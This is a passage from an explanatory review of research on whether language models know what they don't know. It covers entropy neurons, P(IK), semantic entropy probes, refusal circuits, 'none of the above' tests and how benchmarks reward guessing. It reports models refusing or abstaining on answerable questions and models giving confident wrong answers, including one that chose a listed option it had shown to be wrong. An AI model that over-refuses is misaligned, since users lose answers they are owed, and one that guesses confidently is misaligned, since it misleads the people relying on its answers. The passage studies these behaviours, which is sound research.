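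They also looked at repeated text, which a model can usually continue with great confidence. They gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row, and its entropy fell sharply in the second copy. When they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy, which suggests that these heads activate it.

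These experiments tested next-token prediction in ordinary text, not question answering. A neuron that responds to repetition is not evidence that the model can tell whether a claim is true.

### Neurons that follow word frequency

When the context gives little information about the next token, a model can reasonably fall back on how common each token is overall. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count the tokens. The higher the model's entropy, the closer its output tended to be to the overall token frequencies.

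Token frequency neurons in the last layer help control that distance by shifting each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose "the" is 100 times as common as "lake". Adding half of each token's log frequency to its logit multiplies the odds of "the" over "lake" by $100^{0.5}$, or 10, and subtracting it divides them by 10. A token frequency neuron can therefore change the ranking of tokens, unlike an entropy neuron.

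One such neuron in Pythia suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones. This moved the output towards the overall token frequencies, because Pythia tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. When the researchers held the neuron at its average, the model became more confident and its loss on correct predictions fell, so this neuron also slightly raises the loss when the model is right.

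### A test without normalisation

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, removing that step should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each vector's own measure of size with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each change. The models still predicted text almost as well as before.

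In GPT-2 Medium, holding the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages had increased the loss. In the version without normalisation, it had no effect. That version was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original, and its ECE on next tokens rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

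This strongly supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the original model's calibration comes from entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues suspect that removing normalisation also affected calibration in other ways. Fine-tuning may be one cause, because the same neurons had already weakened in a control model fine-tuned with its normalisation intact.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question

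An entropy neuron affects the model's confidence in the next token, whatever that token is. Someone asking a question would find it more useful to know whether the model is likely to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained their base models to estimate this probability, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The model needs a particular answer to estimate their other measure, P(True), but only the question to estimate P(IK).

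They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the network and trained the whole model to predict these labels from the last token of the question. The training used log loss, which is lowest for that question when the predicted probability of "I know" is 20/30, or 0.67.

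P(IK) is therefore the chance that a sampled answer will be right, which isn't always the same as knowledge. Owain Evans, quoted in the paper, suggested the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers in that range at random would be right about three times in four.

The table shows how well P(IK) worked for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. One version trained only on trivia, and the other trained on the first four tasks in the table. Neither trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

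| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. On other tasks, the version trained on trivia ranked questions better than chance, but its probabilities were often far too low. The difference was clearest on arithmetic, where the ranking was already excellent after training on trivia alone, but the Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.042 once training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give.

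Training on more tasks didn't completely solve the problem. On GSM8K, it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. The Brier scores there look better than they should because the model failed most of the problems, so predicting a low probability of success usually gave a good score.

P(IK) responded sensibly to new information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added, although the training questions had come without articles. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK). Hints that led to the right answer raised it more than misleading ones did, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. P(IK) therefore doesn't depend only on the topic of the question, though misleading hints still inflated it somewhat.

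### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Training P(IK) requires questions with known answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. For each question, they sampled ten answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then generated one more answer and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from a single hidden vector, so the trained probe needs no extra samples.

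The probes were tested on the vector at the end of the answer and on the vector at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. At the end of the answer, they predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and questions. At the end of the question, the scores were only slightly lower. A system could therefore decline a question, or send it to a larger model, without first generating an answer.

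The best scores should be treated with some caution. The probe on Llama-2-7B did very well on biomedical questions even when it read an early layer. Many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can do well just by detecting the form of the question.

To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the same trivia questions with and without passages containing the answers. The passages raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. The form of the questions can't explain this change, because the questions were the same.

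In practice, the probe needs to predict errors. The researchers compared it with an accuracy probe, which learns directly from right and wrong answers. The two predicted errors about equally well on the kind of questions used in training. On a question set left out of training, the semantic entropy probe's AUROC averaged 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

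One explanation is that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Another, which could also be true, is that an accuracy probe learns which subjects the model is good at in one set of questions, and this doesn't carry over to the next set.

The probes performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and worse than the other sampling methods. They also share its main weakness, because a question is labelled "low entropy" in training if the model makes the same error in every sample. Where semantic entropy is no better than chance, as it was for GPT-5.4 on several of the sets described earlier, there is little reason to expect probes that approximate it to do better.

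### Known and unknown names

Probes show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals that affect whether a model answers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a sentiment.

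They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the entities in between. They measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names, then looked for features that separated the two groups in all four categories.

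The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models were trained. The unknown-name features were active more often on those songs, and the known-name features less often.

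These features came from the base model, but they also affect the chat model, which the developers had trained to decline some questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model made it refuse nearly every question. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal already present in the base model.

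The researchers had to add a vector about twice as large as the hidden vector, so these results show what the feature can do but not how much it normally contributes. A second experiment gives better evidence of its normal role. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, the model refused much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

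Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. When the model answers a question about a person, some attention heads copy facts from the person's name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less even to a known one.

The smaller model's reports of its own knowledge were much less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it still favoured "yes". Strengthening the features changed this answer only a little, so a signal that affects refusals may have little effect on what the model writes about its knowledge.

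Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact, so the researchers searched for a feature that separated right from wrong answers when the chat model did not refuse. The best feature in an older Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.732 just before the answer began. In ordinary text, it was active in passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

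### A refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever someone asks a question, unless features for a known name suppress it. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", a name it has no information about.

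Experiments supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Claude fairly consistently replied that Michael Batkin plays chess.

Claude's refusals often begin with "I", so the default circuit makes that token more likely than the possible answers unless Claude recognises the name.

The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Once the refusal is turned off, the model produces a plausible answer whether or not it has the fact.

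Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit is probably one of several influences on refusals.

### Familiarity or correctness

The misfires point to the general objection that an internal signal may reflect how familiar a subject is, or how hard a question is, rather than whether the answer is right. Such a signal can still get an excellent score. Suppose a test is split evenly between questions about famous people, of which the model gets 90% right, and questions about obscure people, of which it gets 10% right. A probe that detects only fame, and outputs 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. Within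 either group, its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't distinguish the wrong answers about famous people from the right ones.

The fame detector would be useful for deciding which questions to send to a search engine, but it would be a poor safeguard for a doctor asking about common diseases, because nearly all of those questions fall into the familiar group. The choice of examples can also hide this problem. Ferrando's known and unknown entities, for instance, exclude partly known ones, which are the most likely source of the detector's errors.

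Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures more than how difficult a question is. They trained two models, A and B, to predict it, which had the same architecture but different training text. They then compared the models' P(IK) values on two sets of trivia questions, those only A answered correctly and those only B answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, the two models should give similar values on each set.

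| | Average P(IK), model A | Average P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 questions only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 questions only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions it could answer, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. B predicted its own successes slightly better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to the model, but another model of similar ability can predict that model's successes almost as well.

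More recent papers differ on how far the objection applies. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides errors into two kinds. In some, the model has no relevant association and makes something up. In others, it follows a strong but misleading association. For example, it might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The paper finds that errors from misleading associations involve much the same internal processes as correct recall. Their hidden vectors largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detectors fail on them. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

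*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) looks at individual facts rather than whole entities and finds directions that separate correct from incorrect recall before the model produces the answer. They still separate the two well when the surrounding text changes. These results are evidence that the signals reflect more than whether a name is familiar.

Both findings can hold if the errors they cover have different causes. If a model hasn't retained a fact about a famous person, its answer may rest on only a weak association, which a probe could detect. A misconception that appears often in the training text would produce a strong association. A probe's results would then depend on how many of the errors are misconceptions, and most headline scores don't separate the two kinds of error.

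Such probes may also find less signal in newer models. Kumaran's probe barely beat chance when it read Gemma 4 31B at the end of the question. P(IK) did far better on trivia in 2022, but Kadavath and colleagues used different questions and retrained the whole network, which is much more powerful than fitting a simple probe. Another possible reason for the gap is that a stronger model gets most easy questions right, so difficulty explains fewer of its remaining errors.

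Anyone considering a probe can check for this problem by sorting their own labelled questions into groups of similar difficulty, for example by how often a different model gets them right, and calculating the AUROC within each group. If the probe detects only difficulty, its AUROC will fall to about 0.5. A separate set of common misconceptions in the same field is also useful, because an ordinary test set may contain too few of them to affect the overall score.

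## Adding "none of the above" to the options

Multiple-choice questions normally include a right answer, but options supplied by a user or a search tool may not, so a reliable model has to be able to reject every option. Most tested models often pick a wrong option when the right one is missing, even on questions they answer correctly when it is there. Adding "none of the above" to the options reduces these errors, but it also makes most models reject some right answers.

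### How to run the test

A tester takes questions with known answers and deletes the right option from some of them. The tester then either adds a "none of the above" option with its own letter or says in the instructions that the model may reply "none". The other questions serve as controls, keeping their right answers but using the same none option or instruction. All the lists should be the same length, since a shorter one would reveal that an option is missing.

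The false-answer rate is the share of questions without a right option on which the model picks a listed answer anyway. The false-abstention rate is the share of questions with a right option on which the model chooses none. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Right listed answer | Wrong listed answer | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, right option deleted | – | 12 | 28 |
| 60 questions, right option present | 45 | 6 | 9 |

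The false-answer rate is 12/40, or 30%, and the false-abstention rate is 9/60, or 15%. The six wrong answers in the control set are ordinary mistakes and count towards neither rate. A model that always chose "none of the above" would have a false-answer rate of 0% and a false-abstention rate of 100%, so a low false-answer rate means little without the control set.

The model in the example chose "none" 37 times and was right 28 times, or 76%. That figure depends on how many questions lack a right option. If only 5 in 100 did, and both error rates stayed the same, the model would choose "none" about 18 times per 100 questions and be right fewer than 4 times. A probability for "none" that is calibrated on a test set can therefore be far too high in ordinary use.

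Deleting the labelled answer can leave a correct answer among the options. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, started with 1,237 mathematics questions and excluded 119 because the label looked wrong or another option could also be right. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The labelled answer was 1:04, but the options also included 15:60, which is correct too. Excluding these 119 questions lowered GPT-5's false-answer rate from 17.5% to 11.6%, so a tenth of the questions had produced about 40% of its apparent errors.

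### The least incorrect option

Kadavath and colleagues found some of the early evidence in Anthropic's base models. Replacing an option with "none of the above" significantly reduced the models' accuracy and calibration, although they were well calibrated on ordinary lettered options and true-or-false questions. The drop alone doesn't reveal the cause, since a model that can't answer the original question also has no good basis for detecting that the correct answer is missing.

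Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, reduced this problem by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the correct option with "None of the above". GPT-4o, the best of seven models, chose "None of the above" on 60% of the MMLU questions, while Llama 3 70B chose it on only 23%.

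Suppose a model rates how plausible each city is as the capital of Australia, with 0.9 for Canberra, 0.6 for Sydney, 0.4 for Melbourne and 0.1 for Perth. It picks Canberra whatever order the options are in. If Canberra is missing, it picks Sydney, because it chooses the highest score without checking whether that score is high enough. A "none of the above" option can set a minimum score, but only if the model has learned when to choose it.

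To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues turned every option into a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but also 27% of the wrong ones, while Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options and 58% of the wrong ones. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a general tendency to answer yes would also produce it.

They also took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its chosen option with meaningless tokens. The models then answered 31% to 58% of these questions correctly. This is weaker support than it looks, because guessing randomly among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time.

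### Twenty-eight models and some students

A model could fail these tests just because it avoids the phrase "none of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two versions of suitable MMLU questions. The phrase replaces the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other. The paper excludes questions whose options form a sequence, such as developmental stages, because "an embryo" is nearly right if "a fetus" is removed. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models reasoned step by step.

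| Model | Original question | None is right | None is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |

Accuracy also fell by about 6 points when "none of the above" was a wrong answer, even though it had replaced one of the original wrong options. The models evidently chose "none of the above" too often on some questions and far too rarely on others, so avoiding the phrase can't be the whole explanation.

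People also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier classroom experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. The models' average fell by about twice as much, but on different questions, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

Research on exams also raises the objection that a correct "none" shows a student can recognise wrong answers, which is useful, but not that they know the right one. A student who knows that Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are not the capital of Australia can choose "none of the above" without ever having heard of Canberra.

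Accuracy fell by 66% in business ethics but by only 18% in college mathematics, though the paper's abstract gives smaller figures. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem first and then look for it on the list, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other. If so, a missing answer is easiest to detect when the model can produce the answer without the options.

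The models' confidence gave little sign that the right answer was missing. When "none of the above" replaced it, the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 on average. That drop is tiny beside a 40-point fall in accuracy, although it was measured with immediate answers and so isn't directly comparable with the accuracies in the table.

Tam and colleagues used preference training on questions with a "none of the above" option to teach Llama 3 8B when to choose it. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The average of the two rose by about 10 points, so choosing the option more often explains only part of the change.

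### Questions the model has already solved

Kim and Jung made the best attempt to rule out missing knowledge. They ran each model three times on ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. They then deleted the right option and looked only at the questions that the model had solved in all three runs. A right answer scored 4 points, a wrong one −1 and the word ABSTAIN 0. The prompt included these scores and an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

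GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. They ran at low and medium reasoning effort, respectively, so more reasoning might lower these figures. Reasoning greatly helped some other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option in 13.6% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 69.5% when it answered immediately, although the sets of solved questions differed.

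In two responses, GPT-5 mini worked out the correct answer and noted that it was not listed, but chose a wrong option anyway. On one question, it calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.582 and, with 1.581 removed from the list, chose 1.618 as the closest option. On the other, it got 3, reinterpreted the question as a related problem whose answer is 6, and chose 6. Both times it treated the list as if it had to contain an acceptable answer. That is often sensible when an exam has a misprint, but not when a wrong choice has consequences.

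The wording of the instruction had a large effect. The table gives the percentage of solved questions on which each model chose a wrong option under three instructions with the same scoring rule.

| Model | Maximise the expected score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
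| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

Telling models to abstain when unsure did little for most of them, perhaps because a model that has just calculated 1.582 has no uncertainty about the sum. The prompt needs to include a warning that the list of options may be faulty.

Changing the stated penalty from 0.5 to 2 points, by contrast, moved each model's rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. All the penalties were mild compared with the reward of 4, so this doesn't prove that models are insensitive to penalties. Even with a 2-point penalty, guessing has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one in three.

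Kim and Jung offered ABSTAIN only on questions with no right answer. Without a control set of answerable questions, they can't tell whether the best instruction made the models better at spotting a missing answer or just more willing to abstain on any question. The models may also do worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from a mix of subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option in 42.2% of the cases it had previously solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The mixed questions had fewer options and a different level of difficulty, but the gap is in the same direction as the one Tam and colleagues found.

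### Answer pooling and the cost of a printed option

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both kinds of error on the same questions. Their method, answer pooling, combines the options of several related questions into one list. For example, five questions about an article, each with four options, share a list of 20. The model has to match each question to a different option. They then delete the right answers to two of the five questions and allow the model to write "none".

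They compared this with two single-question formats. One lists "None of these answers is correct" as an option, and the other only mentions in the instructions that the model may write "none". The table gives error rates in percent for some of the eleven models they tested.

| Model | False answers, pooled | False answers, instruction | False answers, printed | False abstentions, pooled | False abstentions, printed |
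|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 4.6 | 16.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 77.7 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 | 93.0 | 38.0 | 3.2 | 26.8 |

All eleven models gave fewer false answers with the printed option than with the pooled list, but ten of them made more false abstentions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made fewer of both errors. For the other ten, the better choice depends on how often the right answer is missing and how serious each kind of error is. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, wrongly rejected a list containing the right answer more than a quarter of the time when the none option was printed, so printing it would be a poor choice in an application where nearly every list contains the right answer.

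The pooled and printed formats differ in more than the none option, because a pooled list is longer and covers several questions. Comparing the printed option with the instruction that allows "none" is fairer. The printed option still produced fewer false answers in all eleven models on these questions. On a set of school reading tests, however, the two formats were nearly equal for the Gemini models and Qwen3-32B. Eltahir and colleagues report no false-abstention rates for the instruction-only format, so it is unknown whether printing the option makes models wrongly abstain more often than the instruction does.

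Accuracy did not predict these errors well. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the pooled questions that still had a right answer, at 75.0% and 75.3%, but their false-answer rates were 27.8% and 69.8%. Model size didn't help much either. Seven of the eight open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, answered at least 87% of the pooled questions that had no right answer. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum, so these figures are for answers given with little or no reasoning.

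### Recognising an answer or eliminating the others

Pooling can also test whether models reach right answers by elimination. A model that recognises the right answer should find it as reliably in a list of 20 as in a list of four, but one that relies on ruling out three weak alternatives will have more trouble when the list includes plausible answers to neighbouring questions. Eltahir and colleagues call the loss of accuracy the elimination credit. With every right answer present, accuracy fell from 95.5% on ordinary questions to 92.3% on pooled ones for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

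With a pool of answers to questions about unrelated articles, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.1%, better than on the ordinary questions, so the loss came from plausible alternatives rather than the length of the list.

Not all of the loss is necessarily elimination credit, though. A model that judges each option separately but imprecisely would also make more mistakes as the number of plausible options grows. Other models also flagged 7.5% of the pooled questions as having more than one possible answer. The test shows that weaker models rely on the competing options being implausible, but it can't distinguish elimination from imprecise recognition.

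The effect of plausible alternatives is clearer in image models. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested models on photographs of birds and dogs, each paired with written descriptions of similar species or breeds. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for 3.2% of the bird photographs and InternVL 2.5 8B for 17.7%. But when the wrong options for the dog photographs came from unrelated subjects, both models chose "none of the above" almost every time.

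The models choose "none of the above" when every alternative is absurd, which counts against the idea that they don't understand the option or have a fixed tendency to avoid it. But they too readily accept an alternative that nearly fits, as the least-incorrect hypothesis predicts.

The same paper includes a test with blurred photographs in which the right description was still on the list. InternVL chose "none of the above" 85% to 97% of the time, while Qwen chose it 5% to 10% of the time and otherwise kept guessing. Atabuzzaman and colleagues consider InternVL's behaviour appropriate. It is an appropriate way to express doubt, but the answer is false because one of the descriptions was right. InternVL seems to have used "none of the above" to mean "I can't tell". If a model uses the option for both meanings, that option's probability can't be read as the chance that every listed answer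 is wrong.

### Abstentions that the prompt creates

An extra option can also lead a model to abstain on questions it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer, but when they added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The effect was strongest for GPT-5.4 nano on a set of artificial logic problems, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

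An irrelevant word had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". Models offered "True", "False" and "Cerulean" often picked Cerulean, and one wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Having an extra option mattered more than what it was called. Changing its position in the list or replacing the words with letters made little difference.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer many of the questions they declined, because the models got about 66% of them right once the extra option was removed. But guessing between true and false would get 50% right. If a model could solve some of the questions and guessed on the rest, a score of 66% would mean that it could solve about a third. Most of the abstentions could therefore reflect real uncertainty, which would also explain why abstentions became more common as the problems needed more steps.

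The models' written reasoning is better evidence of an artefact. Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion of each chain of reasoning. In 40.6% of the abstentions, the reasoning supported the correct label, but the model still answered "Unknown". The classifier can misread a long argument, so the exact share is uncertain.

Instruction tuning seems to affect how often models choose "Unknown". Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, the tuned versions chose it more often than the base versions, but the difference had nearly disappeared at 31 billion parameters. The effect of adding "Unknown" also depends on the type of question. On four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, adding it changed accuracy by at most 4.2 points, and the models rarely chose it.

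In logic problems, "Unknown" is a technical term meaning that the premises don't settle the matter, which may partly explain the difference. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the problem was unanswerable, not that the model was unable to solve it. If these explanations are accurate, the abstentions were wrong answers about the premises rather than expressions of uncertainty. A prompt could separate the two by offering both "the premises don't settle this" and "I'm not sure". A multiple-choice prompt could likewise offer both "none of these is correct" and "I don't know".

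## Training a model to answer, hedge or say it does not know

A prompt can offer "I'm not sure" as a choice, but training largely determines when a model chooses it. Most benchmarks, and many of the rewards used in training, score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Developers have tried to correct this with special tokens, examples of the model's own errors, and rewards for accurate confidence. These methods help most on questions like those used in training and least on obscure facts the model never learned.

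### Why text prediction produces false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, begin with base models. They show that writing only valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as in the training data, and half are random picks from a set of plausible errors. A language model can take this test by accepting every text whose probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Its error rate when writing then satisfies

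$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, compares the accepted texts' total probability under the model with their total probability in the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from the texts above the threshold. Each error there has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model rejects. If these make up 10% of the training data, a model with a small $\delta$ also puts about 10% of its probability below the threshold. Nearly all of that goes to errors, because there are few valid texts and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

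Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so its judging error is 0.5. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997.

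Log loss keeps $\delta$ small because, if $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the accepted texts' probabilities would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar argument.

### Facts that appear once

A second theorem estimates how many facts a model will get wrong. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of seeing something new. If 20 of 100 birds sighted belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many others never appear at all. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

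$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. People often quote this as "if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model gets at least 20% wrong". With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the minimum is 18%. With one million, it is only 8%, because the third term is much larger.

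The theorem explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. It explains invented book and article references less well, because most publications are also mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may be a poor way to store titles.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the bound. A calibrated text predictor learns how often writers answer a question, whether or not it can answer correctly. However, the bound doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but has a large $\delta$, meaning it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. An assistant can depart from the training text in this way and still give confidence figures that match its accuracy.

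### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing is the best strategy however unsure the model is. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first three columns are percentages of the questions, and the last is right answers minus wrong answers.

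| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The ranking reversed when the prompt said that only right answers earned credit and told the models to guess. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

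Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, admitting uncertainty could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

### The threshold rule

The remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining 0, and a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

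$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2, so it should answer.

To test how scoring affects incentives, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer a SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

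| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
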